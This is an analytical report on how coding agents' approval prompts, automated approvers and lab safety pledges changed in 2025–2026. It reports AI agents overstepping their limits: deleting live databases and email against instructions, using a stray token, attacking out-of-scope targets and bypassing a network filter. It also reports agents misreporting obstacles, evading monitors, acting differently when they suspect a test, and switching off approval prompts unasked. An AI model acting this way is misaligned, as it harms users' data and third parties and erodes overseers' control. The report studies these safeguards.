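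People also disagree widely about how much to trust an agent with the same kind of work. Wu and colleagues asked developers how much autonomy they gave agents in 11 development activities. Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation, compared with only 2.1% for differences between activities. Even for security and compliance work, 39% gave the agent high autonomy. Most of the rest of the variation was unexplained, and some of it may come from individuals who trust an agent with one job and not another. Still, the average developer's caution seems to depend less on the type of work than a risk-based policy would require.

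Users can have better reason to trust the environment an agent runs in than the agent itself. Some of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees were less attentive because they relied on a sandbox or on their employer's safeguards, and 82.2% of survey respondents were more willing to grant permissions in a controlled or isolated environment. This is reasonable if the sandbox covers everything the agent can reach, but few users are likely to check.

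### Work that cannot wait for an answer

Other people switch approval prompts off because nobody will be there to answer them. A developer quoted in Anthropic's customer stories started an agent at 10 p.m., and it worked until 5 a.m. and produced three pull requests. During such a job, prompts could protect something only by stopping the work, so turning them off is not a sign of inattention.

Before auto mode arrived in March 2026, many people who ran long tasks may have chosen bypass mode because the alternative, a sandbox, took work to maintain. Some may have kept using bypass mode out of habit even after auto mode gave them a better option.

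The 25% figure probably understates how much work runs in bypass mode, because it covers only interactive sessions, in which a person is at least nominally present. Anthropic says non-interactive use, which its study of 400,000 sessions also leaves out, is a substantial share of activity. Scripts and scheduled jobs most need to run without prompts, but these studies don't report how many of them use bypass mode.

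### What might bring people back

Neither survey reports how many people switched a safeguard off for each of these reasons. But Wu and colleagues asked developers what would make them willing to give agents more autonomy, and 175 gave usable answers. Reliability was the most common answer (66%). More than half (59%) wanted at least one of three other things: to observe the agent's work (35%), to keep the agent within limits (34%), or to be able to contain or undo its mistakes (19%). One developer would grant broad freedom if the agent could not easily cause "a large, silent failure".

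These answers suggest that many people who dislike prompts would still accept other safeguards. They give only modest support to reversibility, which came up least often of the four. People may take the ability to undo for granted when they work on code under version control, or they may not think of it until they have lost something. They may also ask for limits in a survey that they would not put up with at work.

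By the end of April 2026, sessions using Codex's automated approver accounted for most of the desktop app's token use inside OpenAI. Trębacz and colleagues don't say whether those users had previously answered prompts in the default mode or used Full Access mode. It is therefore unclear whether the approver mainly added protection that Full Access users had lacked or mainly replaced default-mode users' own judgment with a model's.

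Newer usage figures from Claude Code could show more clearly why people use bypass mode. On 14 August 2026, a week after publishing the 25% figure, Anthropic began making auto mode the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans, though people who had already chosen another default could keep it. If people used bypass mode mainly to avoid interruptions and leave the agent working unattended, its share of sessions should have fallen substantially since then. If the share has hardly changed, habit, trust or the use of containers would be a better explanation. To tell these apart, Anthropic would also need to report how many of the remaining bypass sessions run inside a container.

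## Whether vendors' and laboratories' safeguards weakened in 2025 and 2026

Anthropic's August 2026 change of default was one of several changes that year to how coding agents ask for permission. A default matters more than an option because it applies to everyone who doesn't change it. Claude Code and Cursor both made an automated approver the default. Codex began offering one but still sends requests to the user by default. Gemini CLI and GitHub Copilot also still ask the user by default.

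Approval prompts became rarer, which could mean either that safeguards weakened or that other safeguards replaced the prompts. Some changes weakened a safeguard and others strengthened one. It is unclear which the largest changes did, because the vendors haven't published how much harm got through before and after them.

| Date | Product | Change | Judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | GitHub Copilot | Asks before editing certain sensitive files | Strengthened |
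| 9 March 2026 | GitHub Copilot | A menu offers two settings with no approval prompts; asking stays the default | Erosion for people who choose them without a sandbox |
| 24 March 2026 | Claude Code | Auto mode arrives as an optional preview | Replacement for people leaving bypass mode |
| April 2026 | Codex | Auto-review arrives as an option | Replacement for people leaving Full Access |
| 22 May 2026 | Cursor | New users can no longer choose "Ask Every Time" | Slight erosion |
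| 29 May 2026 | Cursor | Auto-review becomes the recommended default | Undecided |
| 17 June 2026 | GitHub Copilot | Companies can forbid their staff to skip prompts | Strengthened |
| 14 August 2026 | Claude Code | Auto mode becomes the default on Pro, Max and Team plans | Undecided |
| Autumn 2026 | Claude Code | Auto mode becomes the built-in start mode on other plans too | Undecided |
| 1 October 2026 | Cursor | Users can stop the agent reading files outside the project | Strengthened, but optional |
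| Late October 2026 | Most Claude apps | Auto mode becomes the default on Pro, Max and Team plans | Undecided |

### Claude Code's move to auto mode

Auto mode launched in March as an opt-in preview, and Anthropic still recommended using it in isolated environments. The Decoder's *Claude Code's new Auto Mode tries to balance safety and speed* listed actions the approver blocked at launch, including production deployments, mass deletion in cloud storage and running scripts downloaded from outside. The preview removed no safeguards from manual mode and gave people using bypass mode a safer alternative.

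The August change was different because it switched users who had never picked a mode from manual approval to auto mode, with a notice. Users who had set a default kept it, and Anthropic asked them once whether they wanted to switch. Someone whose default was bypass mode stayed in it unless they accepted.

So the new default mainly moved people who had been answering prompts. Suppose that 10 of every 100 users read their prompts and catch 90% of harmful actions, 65 approve almost everything and catch 10%, and 25 use bypass mode by default and catch none. If the first two groups switch to an approver that catches 83%, the rate in Anthropic's test on real overreach, and the bypass users stay where they are, the average share of harmful actions caught rises from 15.5% to about 62%. This happens even though the 10 careful users lose some protection and the bypass users gain none. Whether the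 change counts as replacement depends mostly on how many people were approving prompts without reading them.

Auto mode also weakens the safeguard of clarifying questions. It encourages the agent to keep working instead of stopping to ask, though the agent still asks when the user's request depends on it. The approver can make up for some of the lost questions by blocking actions the user didn't authorize, but it can't help when an action is within the user's request and rests on a misunderstanding, such as rewriting the wrong one of two similar reports.

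Claude Code also promotes auto mode when people are most likely to want it. Since version 2.1.247, many prompts for shell commands have included an option to approve the command and switch the session to auto mode.

Anthropic has mostly tightened the rules within auto mode, but it has loosened one. Successive versions added blocks on merging code that no person has approved, deleting tests that guard security features, printing live passwords and using the host machine's own credentials. Before version 2.1.203, the approver blocked any direct push to a project's default branch, the main shared version of its code. Since version 2.1.211, it has generally allowed such pushes while still checking them for secrets and other dangerous content. This saves a routine interruption, and a project's own branch protection can still stop the push. But the change looks like a weaker safeguard for projects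 that release their default branch automatically and have no branch protection, because a faulty change could reach customers before a colleague reviews it.

Later in the year, Anthropic made auto mode the default starting mode for interactive sessions in the terminal and in VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, without limiting this to certain plans. The change began with version 2.1.283. Soldani (2026) checked version 2.1.246 on 26 August and version 2.1.322 on 12 November for *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, so the change probably came between those dates.

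On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps the following week for Pro, Max and Team users. It said it had used its findings to strengthen auto mode across its products, but that the published data applied only to Claude Code. This gap matters because an app that handles email or calendars takes more irreversible actions than one that edits code under version control, so the same rate of missed harm could do more damage there.

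Users can now also turn off the prompt that bypass mode shows before critical deletions. This weakens the safeguard, but only for people who had already given up nearly every other check.

### Codex and Cursor

OpenAI's *Sandbox & approvals* (2025) shows that by August 2025 Codex could already edit files and run commands in the project folder without asking. It needed approval to use the network or work elsewhere on the computer. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the operating system enforces the sandbox, and network access is off by default. OpenAI had thus already replaced many prompts with a limit on what the agent could reach. The Full Access setting also existed in 2025.

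In March 2026, OpenAI tested a feature called Smart Approvals, which sent approval requests to a second agent. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Approval Modes and Sandbox Security Model*, calls this agent a "guardian subagent". Auto-review followed in April. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the feature changes only the reviewer, and the main agent keeps the same sandbox, network limits and file limits. A person is still the default reviewer.

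Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex stops for a person about 200 times less often with Auto-review than with manual approval. In their snapshot of internal use, the reviewer denied seven of the 720 requests to leave the sandbox. The agent found a safer route in four of those cases and asked the user in the other three. The reviewer is stricter than a prompt in one respect, because it considers a user's override of a denial but can still refuse if its policy forbids the action.

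Auto-review clearly adds protection for users who would otherwise choose Full Access, because it restores the sandbox and adds a reviewer. It is unclear whether it weakens protection for users who read the prompts, for the same reason as with auto mode, although the sandbox limits the damage a bad decision can do.

OpenAI restricts its own staff more than its customers. The configuration shown in OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* turns on Auto-review, keeps the agent in a sandbox, and requires approval for unfamiliar websites. Customers can still choose Full Access unless their employer forbids it.

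Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, went further than Codex by changing its recommended setting. According to a reply in the Cursor forum thread *'Composer 2 Fast' prompting to approve most, if not all*, version 2.0 offered three choices: ask every time, run commands in a sandbox (the recommended choice), or run everything. The changelog in Cursor's *Run Modes* shows that the company stopped offering "Ask Every Time" to new users on 22 May 2026. New users can still get the same behaviour by choosing "Allowlist", which runs only pre-approved actions without asking, and leaving the list empty, but they are less likely to find this option.

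A week later, Cursor made its own Auto-review, a separate product from OpenAI's, the recommended default. Calls known to be safe run immediately, other shell commands run in a sandbox where possible, and a model reviews the rest. When the model blocks an action, the agent can try something else or still ask the user to approve it.

Unlike Claude Code's approver, Cursor's can read files on the user's machine, including a script that a command is about to run. This should help it catch dangers hidden in those files, which approvers that see only the command tend to miss, but it also exposes the approver to any instructions an attacker has hidden there. Cursor warns that its approver can wrongly approve or reject commands but gives no error rates, so there is no good basis for saying whether the new default weakened the earlier safeguard or replaced it with a comparable one.

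The October change partly fixed an older weakness. By default, Cursor's agent can read files anywhere on the computer without asking, except some protected ones. Users can now make it ask before reading outside the project, and administrators on Enterprise plans can require this. But most users will probably keep the default, and the setting has no effect in "Run Everything" mode.

### Gemini CLI and GitHub Copilot

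By default, Google's command-line agent, Gemini CLI, asks before it writes a file or runs a shell command. Google's *Core concepts* describes two looser settings, one that allows file edits without asking and another, YOLO ("You Only Look Once"), that allows everything. The software can also save snapshots for rollback. According to Google's *Policy engine*, when nobody is there to answer, Gemini CLI refuses any action that needs approval. That is safe, but it makes the default setting a poor choice for overnight work. Google's documentation doesn't date these settings, so it doesn't show whether the default has changed.

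GitHub Copilot's record is more mixed. In September 2025, GitHub added a confirmation step before the agent changed certain sensitive files (GitHub, 2025). In March 2026, VS Code added a menu that let users keep the default, which asks for approval, or choose "Bypass Approvals" or "Autopilot" (Visual Studio Magazine, *Hands On with VS Code 1.111 Autopilot Preview*, 2026). In Autopilot, according to GitHub (2026), agents approve their own actions, retry after errors and work until the task is complete.

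Both settings remove the prompts without providing another approver, so choosing either one weakens the safeguards unless a sandbox protects whatever the agent could damage. Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions* warns that Copilot's sandbox covers only terminal commands, and Microsoft's *Secure development with AI in VS Code* adds that it allows outbound network access by default. An agent could therefore send a private file to a stranger even with the sandbox on.

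Techzine's *VS Code 1.124 Autopilot enabled by default* reported in June 2026 that Microsoft had enabled Autopilot for all users. Microsoft still lists manual permissions as the default for new Copilot sessions, so the change is probably a smaller erosion of safeguards than it sounds. Most likely, all users can now select Autopilot, but their sessions don't start in it.

Copilot now also has a middle setting, "Assisted permissions", in which a model reviews each action and refers any it doesn't approve to the user. In auto mode, by contrast, the agent usually looks for another route when an action is blocked. Asking the user keeps a person involved in doubtful cases, but the work stops when nobody is there to answer.

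Copilot sessions that use a worktree, a separate working copy of the project's files, always run every action without asking, and users can't change this. The copy protects the user's own files from unwanted edits, so Microsoft has a good case that it replaces approval prompts when the work consists only of editing files. But running without approval weakens the safeguards on actions that reach outside the copy, such as sending a message or changing a database on another server.

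### What stayed fixed

Some limits remained even as the defaults changed. In auto mode, Anthropic's "hard denies" are actions the approver is supposed never to allow, even at the user's request, and they include sending code or secrets to outsiders. To do it anyway, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. Companies can add their own hard denies.

Claude Code also still returns to manual approval after repeated blocks. The thresholds are the same as in March, and users can't change them. This rule works only if a person is present. In a scripted run with no way to ask anyone, Claude Code refuses the blocked action and the agent carries on. This is hardly unsafe in a single case, but it gives an agent that keeps looking for ways around its blocks many more attempts. Codex instead stops the run after repeated denials.

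Administrators gained stronger controls. Anthropic lets them disable auto mode, bypass mode or both, and Soldani considers a managed policy the only layer of Claude Code's controls that a user cannot unset. Codex lets administrators forbid running without a sandbox, and in Gemini CLI their policies override the user's. Copilot gained a comparable control in June 2026, when GitHub's *Enterprise-managed settings now support bypass permission controls* (2026) announced that companies could prevent agents from skipping permission prompts.

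This pattern fits the prediction that customers who can hold a vendor to account get better safeguards. Anthropic gave Enterprise administrators extra time before changing their default, while individual subscribers got a week's notice. A person working alone has no administrator to stop them from switching off every safeguard. But administrators can also use their controls to loosen an organization's settings. Garner Health made auto mode the default for all 550 employees, and another company could choose bypass mode.

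### Three incidents and what changed afterwards

In July 2025, the investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He wrote on X that he had told it not to make further changes without permission, and that it had then deleted his live database. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives. The agent told him that a rollback wouldn't work, but he tried one and recovered the data.

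No barrier separated the agent from the live database. Lemkin's freeze was only an instruction, and the agent had enough access to violate it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones. He also promised a mode for planning work without changing code. Both measures strengthen protection without adding a confirmation prompt, and separating the databases works even if the agent misunderstands its instructions.

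Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, had a similar problem in February 2026 with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own machines. She had told it to confirm before acting, but it began deleting her email. Messages from her phone didn't stop it, so she ran to the computer to stop it there. Yue explained on X that the agent had behaved well for weeks on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that the software had to compress the conversation to fit the model's memory, and her instruction was lost.

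The missing safeguard here was an approval check outside the model. The agent responded by saving the rule in its notes, which is only another instruction. It is unclear whether OpenClaw's developers changed the software because of her case. Claude Code has the same weakness, because its approver reads limits such as "don't push" from the conversation, and Anthropic warns that compressing the conversation can remove them. Anthropic advises users who need a guarantee to write a rule that forbids the action, because the software stores such rules separately from the conversation.

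In the third case, in April 2026, Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental companies, wrote on X that an agent had deleted the company's live database and backups in nine seconds. The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a test environment when it ran into a problem with its credentials. In an unrelated file, it found an access token that it should never have been able to use, and used it to tell Railway, the company's hosting provider, to delete a storage volume.

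Several safeguards were missing. The token, which Crane had created to manage web addresses, also allowed deletions. Railway's interface carried out the request without confirmation, and the backups were in the same volume as the data. Railway later recovered the data and changed the interface to delay such deletions, which makes them reversible whichever agent a customer uses. Cursor's documented protection against deleting files might not have helped, since the agent sent a web request instead of deleting a file on the computer. Cursor made Auto-review its default about a month later, but nothing in its changelog connects the two events.

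These are users' own accounts of events that attracted attention, so they can't show how common such losses are or whether they became more common. They do support part of the replacement argument, because Replit and Railway both responded by limiting what an agent could destroy rather than relying on people to read more prompts. Both companies made these changes after the loss and public embarrassment, though either could have made them earlier.

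### Pledges and pauses at the laboratories

The companies that train the models face a similar choice about whether to keep safeguards that slow their own work, with more at stake. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the precautions the company will take as its models become more dangerous. Earlier versions included a pledge to pause development if the company's safeguards were inadequate, but version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped it. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

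Anthropic's new policy is the clearest case of erosion among the laboratories. It relies on published safety roadmaps and risk reports, which may help outsiders notice a danger but don't oblige the company to stop. The reasoning behind it also matches the race model, in which a team with a rival close behind has the most to lose from caution. Anthropic could argue that pausing alone would achieve little if a less careful company took the lead. That may be a good reason to drop its pledge to pause, but the new policy is still less protective.

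The same laboratories later stopped some work. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking abilities. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that OpenAI had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

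In September, an agent in training got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026) reported that OpenAI then said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools. OpenAI also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (Reuters, 2026), citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorized scope. OpenAI thus gave up a product launch over overreach, the same fault that approval prompts and automated approvers are meant to catch.

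Anthropic's models broke into three organizations' systems during badly configured tests. The company said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside tests of hacking ability and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

These pauses count against the simplest version of the erosion argument, that no company can slow down while its rivals keep going. They were expensive, and no law required them. But each followed an incident or a failed test, and each company decided for itself when to resume. Pauses protect people only while they last, so it matters more whether stricter training environments and tests are still in place in the autumn of 2027, and the question remains open for now.

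### Why vendors' own tests cannot settle it

Anthropic and OpenAI have published more about their approvers than many companies would, but their tests don't compare the harm that got through on similar work before and after a change.

The products also change faster than they are tested. Claude Code's approver ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 at launch and later moved to Sonnet 5 by default, and Anthropic can switch the model remotely. The block rules changed in at least eight versions between 2.1.195 and 2.1.261. The error rates from March therefore can't establish how accurate the current approver is, though it may well be better than the one tested.

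A vendor also decides what counts as a correct answer. OpenAI's approver allowed 99.1% of a sample of requests that employees had already approved. OpenAI reasonably treats this figure as a measure of usability, but it is weak evidence of good judgment, because some employees approve requests without understanding them and an approver that allowed everything would score 100%.

OpenAI's safety tests use invented cases. The approver stopped 90.3% of overreach and 99.3% of prompt injections that tried to run outside code, steal secrets or upload data. When other kinds of attack are included, such as destructive deletions, the second figure falls to 90.2%. Trębacz and colleagues say the approver allowed most of the additional cases because they weren't serious enough, and that researchers often agreed. They may be right, but OpenAI benefits when its agent is interrupted less, and its own staff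 drew the line between serious and trivial. Trębacz and colleagues don't report how many of the same cases a person would have stopped, so the results can't show whether the new safeguard protects as well as the old one. They also say that testers misled the approver into allowing commands, and that it shouldn't be treated as a guarantee.

The results of even honest tests at a vendor's own offices may not apply elsewhere. OpenAI's employees use Auto-review with a required sandbox and a restricted network, so a mistaken approval is less likely to do damage there than on a customer's loosely configured laptop.

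Anthropic's staggered rollout offers a better test. Anthropic changed the default for Pro, Max and Team users on 14 August but left Enterprise and API customers in manual mode for longer. Anthropic could count serious, unrequested harm per million actions in both groups during that interval and compare each group with its own earlier rate. If harm fell among the users who switched and stayed level among the others, that would be good evidence of replacement. An outside auditor would need to define the harm in advance and see all sessions, including those Anthropic's safety system never flagged.

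## Whether more capable agents raise the cost or the value of safeguards

A more capable agent usually makes fewer mistakes per action, which makes safeguards less valuable. But people also give it more work and access to more important systems, so there is more for safeguards to protect. An audit could find that harm per million actions had fallen while total harm to users had risen, because agents were taking more actions. A more capable agent also gets more done in an hour, so each hour it spends waiting for approval delays more work.

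### Why safer actions can add up to more harm

Suppose an agent takes 200 actions a day and one in 10,000 is harmful. On average, it takes a harmful action every 50 days. Its successor takes 4,000 actions a day, of which only one in 40,000 is harmful, so it takes a harmful action every 10 days on average. Each of the successor's actions is a quarter as likely to be harmful, but it takes 20 times as many actions, so it takes five times as many harmful ones.

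The table assumes that each harmful action costs $10,000, that judging a prompt takes 30 seconds, and that the reviewer refuses 13.6% of harmful actions, as Anthropic's paid testers did.

| | First agent | Successor |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss per day | $200 | $1,000 |
| Value of a sandbox that prevents half the loss | $100 a day | $500 a day |
| Value of one approval prompt | 13.6 cents | 3.4 cents |
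| Time needed to judge a prompt for every action | 1 hour 40 minutes | 33 hours 20 minutes |

If the agent takes n actions a day, a safeguard that stops a share d of the harmful ones saves n × p × d × L a day. This saving has grown fivefold, while some costs, such as an administrator's time maintaining a sandbox, stay about the same however much the agent does. But approving every action costs n × c, so n cancels out and approval is worthwhile only if p × d × L > c, as before. Since p has fallen to a quarter of what it was, approval prompts are harder to justify.

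A sandbox also makes some tasks fail, and the number of failures grows with the workload. If it ruins the same share of twenty times as many tasks, failures rise twentyfold while the harm it prevents rises only fivefold. It is unclear whether stronger agents lose a smaller share. In tests by Davidovich and colleagues, Grok 4.5 did better than GPT-5.6 Luna without restrictions and lost less when restricted. But in the POLAR experiment, vetoes hurt the stronger models more.

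Wider access can reverse the result for prompts because it raises L. If the successor's mistakes cost more than $40,000 on average, each prompt is worth more than it was with the first agent. In its February 2026 study, Anthropic found few uses that combined high risk with high autonomy, but it expected them to become more common as agents spread beyond software. Greater skill can also increase the potential harm, even without wider access. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), two newer OpenAI models took over a well-defended simulated company network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed.

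The successor may still be worth using. If it does twenty times as much useful work, it does a quarter as much harm per piece of work, and many users would accept more total harm in return for the extra work. A customer whose records it deletes may object, since the extra work benefits someone else.

### More work per person and costlier waiting

The twentyfold increase in the example is invented, but agents are getting cheaper to run. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work at less than a third of the cost. A company with a fixed budget could therefore run more than three times as many such tasks. Use is also growing. Anthropic reports that the share of GitHub projects with coding agent activity more than doubled after late 2025, and that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with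 it. Neither of Anthropic's figures measures how many actions each person's agents take.

A faster agent could have done more work in the time it spends waiting for approval. In simulations by OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra took about 40 minutes per computer-use task and scored 72.6%, while GPT-5.6 Sol took about 75 minutes and scored 65.7%. A 20-minute wait would lengthen Astra's task by half and Sol's by about a quarter. If we treat the scores as success rates, Astra could have completed about 1.1 tasks during an hour's wait, and Sol about 0.5.

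The loss is smaller if the agent can do other work while it waits. An agent that needs approval to send one report could check the figures in the next. A delay also matters little if nobody needs the result until tomorrow.

### Supervision thins as tasks get harder

People seem to supervise individual actions less when the work is complex. In a sample of tool calls from its public API, Anthropic found some human involvement in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and 67% on highly complex tasks, such as writing a compiler.

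Anthropic gives two likely explanations. Approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, and complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users, who tend to give agents more freedom. It couldn't test the second explanation directly because the API data don't show how long someone has been using Claude.

Both percentages are probably too high. Claude made the classifications, and Anthropic's staff checked some of them. Claude was nearly always right when it reported that nobody was involved, but it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. For example, a conversation might contain a person's message only because the agent was moderating it. On the other hand, Anthropic couldn't see whether a customer's staff reviewed the results later.

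The study compares easy and hard tasks at one time, so it doesn't show that supervision declines as models improve. But supervision would decline if people give better models harder tasks. Someone with time to check 100 actions a day could check half of the first agent's actions in the example, but only 2.5% of its successor's. Longer unattended turns and declining attention over a session would further reduce the share of harmful actions that people catch.

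### Fewer unauthorized actions in OpenAI's tests

The best published evidence that newer models make fewer mistakes per task comes from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a report on the model's abilities and risks. OpenAI gave its models tasks with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions in realistic email, messaging, sales and other office applications, but every task had a safe solution. It ran the tests with and without a confirmation policy, which is a set of instructions on when the agent must get the user's approval, such as before certain purchases.

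| Unwanted outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 18.8% | 3.4% | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorized transaction | 38.0% | 6.8% | 7.4% | 4.3% |
| Data leak | 14.1% | 4.3% | 8.8% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorized message | 12.9% | 1.7% | 8.4% | 1.4% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The policy lowered the overall rate of unauthorized transactions by 10.8 percentage points for Sol but only 0.4 for Astra. OpenAI doesn't report how often each model asks for confirmation. If they ask about equally often, the policy prevents much less harm with Astra for the same inconvenience to users. That supports the view that better agents need fewer confirmations, although the policy still prevented more than a third of Astra's unauthorized transactions.

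OpenAI trained Astra specifically to be careful with consequential actions, and that training, rather than greater capability, may be what made it safer. Among the older models, GPT-5.6 Terra had a lower overall rate than Sol without the policy (13.5%), even though Sol scored higher on three of OpenAI's four health benchmarks and tied on the fourth. A company could therefore make its next model more capable without making it more careful.

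OpenAI also replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff, using a model to simulate the results of the agent's actions. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, such as deleting cloud data without asking, in 73 of Sol's runs and 34 of Astra's. At that rate, Astra would match Sol's total if people gave it a little more than twice as many tasks. Astra was flagged more often for searching for credentials, however, and its reasoning suggested that it suspected a test in 9.6% of runs, compared with 2.8% for Sol. Astra was still flagged less often for serious misbehaviour when runs in which either model voiced such a suspicion were left out.

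Resistance to prompt injection improved much more. In OpenAI's automated tests, the share of hidden instructions that succeeded fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, about an eighteenfold reduction. That would almost offset a twentyfold increase in exposure to attacks, though attackers will adapt to the new model.

The next generation may not have continued the trend. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a review of the model's system card by the blogger thezvi, reports that OpenAI found GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, including tests of agents' work. If mistakes per task stay level while each task gets much cheaper, total harm will probably rise because people will run more tasks. The new model was also more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports, which weakens supervision by people who review an agent's work only at the end.

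There is less evidence about Anthropic's models. *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* cites a 0.3% rate of destructive actions by the final version of Claude Mythos Preview in one set of tests.

### A test in which the newer model overreached more

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organization, found the opposite ranking before Astra's release. Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, gave OpenAI's models difficult hacking challenges in a simulation and specified what they were allowed to attack. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed an unrequested attack on outside software in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 never did.

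These rates don't apply to ordinary office work. AISI designed the scenarios to elicit such behaviour and switched off the classifiers OpenAI uses to try to block it. Astra may also have acted more freely because it suspected it was in a simulation. The set-up seems to affect the rate a lot, since OpenAI's system card reports the behaviour in 60 of 499 runs (12%) in what appears to be an earlier round of the same test.

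Differences in skill may explain part of the gap between the models. Some runs used up their budget before the model finished an attack, so a faster model would complete more attacks even if it were no more willing to try. This offers little reassurance to someone choosing safeguards, because the damage depends on both willingness and skill.

OpenAI had run a similar test, giving the models very hard hacking tasks with a forbidden shortcut nearby. Sol made a substantial attempt to use the shortcut in 55.4% of runs, and Astra never did. Astra's restraint in that test evidently didn't carry over to AISI's scenarios. Together, the two results make it hard to say whether overreach in hacking tasks is rising or falling, and a company that had seen only one of them would have wrongly predicted the other.

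Overreach occurs across models and outside simulations. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that in AISI's hacking evaluations, every model tested by July sometimes took an out-of-scope or prohibited action. In August, AISI reported 19 such actions in 10 of 122 runs, and some of the actions were aimed at real people. Seventeen came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two from GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert, but stopping an agent doesn't undo what it has already done to other people.

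A one-sentence safeguard still helped. Souly and colleagues took the ten scenarios in which Astra had overreached most and added that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope. Astra's unrequested attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49.

### How capable agents could make safeguards cheaper

A capable agent can help protect people from its own mistakes. Before changing 300 customer records, it could try the change on a copy of the database, save the old values, and write and test a script that restores them. A less capable agent might need a programmer to do all this. If the agent does it in a minute, making the change reversible takes people less work, and a confirmation prompt may no longer be worthwhile.

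A more capable agent could also ask better questions, such as by showing a person one summary with a few examples and any records that look unusual, instead of 300 commands. The person would need less effort to review the request and could notice a mistake more easily. In the ten AISI scenarios where Astra had overreached most in early testing, it asked for permission at least once in 82% of runs, while Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked.

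But an agent's question is a safeguard only if someone answers it. AISI's software always replied with the same automatic message, telling the agent to use its best judgement. In 44% of runs Astra treated this as permission, sometimes after recognizing that the message was probably automatic. Software can prevent this failure by blocking any action that needs approval when nobody is there to give it, as Gemini CLI does.

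Agents don't necessarily ask about the right things. Anthropic found that when Claude Code stopped by itself, it did so to offer a choice between approaches 35% of the time and to seek approval for an action only 11% of the time. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may stop at the wrong moments.

Better models should also make better automated approvers. In the worked example, an approver that caught 83% of harmful actions would cut the successor's harmful actions from 0.1 a day to 0.017, slightly below the first agent's rate with no safeguard. The approver would also need to block fewer harmless actions. At auto mode's rate of 0.4%, it would block 16 a day if it checked all 4,000 actions.

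An approver built on the same model as the agent may share its misjudgments. If both treat "clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite shared history, the approver won't block the overwrite. Monitoring an agent's reasoning may also become less useful. OpenAI found that Astra's written reasoning revealed less about its misbehaviour than that of earlier models, and that Astra could sometimes evade monitors when testers told it to. OpenAI still added monitoring to all of Astra's tool use by customers, at what it calls a significant computing cost, so it evidently didn't think that a more careful model needed fewer safeguards.

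The agent also shouldn't control the safeguards that protect against it. An undo script is useless if the agent can delete the saved values the script needs. The PocketOS agent, for example, deleted the backups along with the database. In one of OpenAI's replayed tasks, a user asked Astra to set up an hourly helper to fix failing code checks. Astra gave the helper far more access than it needed and turned off its approval prompts without asking.

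### Messages, payments and published data

Even the most skilled agent can't undo a message that someone has read. Recovering a payment usually requires the recipient or a bank to cooperate. A company can make a leaked password useless by replacing it, but it can't make a patient's medical history private again once strangers have copied it.

With the confirmation policy, Astra took no destructive actions in OpenAI's office tests and disrupted a service in only 0.3% of the relevant tests. It failed more often with transactions, data leaks and messages, which made up nearly all of its remaining failures. If that pattern holds elsewhere, saved copies will prevent a smaller share of the harm as agents improve, and limits on whom an agent can pay or contact will matter more.

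Approval prompts can remain worthwhile for payments even with a very good agent. Suppose one payment in 4,000 is wrong, each wrong payment loses $20,000, and a bookkeeper who knows the suppliers catches half of the errors. Each prompt then saves $2.50 on average, about three times the 83 cents it costs. A faster agent doesn't give the company more suppliers to pay, so the bookkeeper may see no more prompts than before.

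Messages are harder to safeguard because a faster agent can send more of them. Approving each of 4,000 replies a day would take over 33 hours, but without a check, a mistake in one template could reach every customer within minutes. The software could hold each new template until a person has read a few examples. It could also limit how many messages go out in the first hour.
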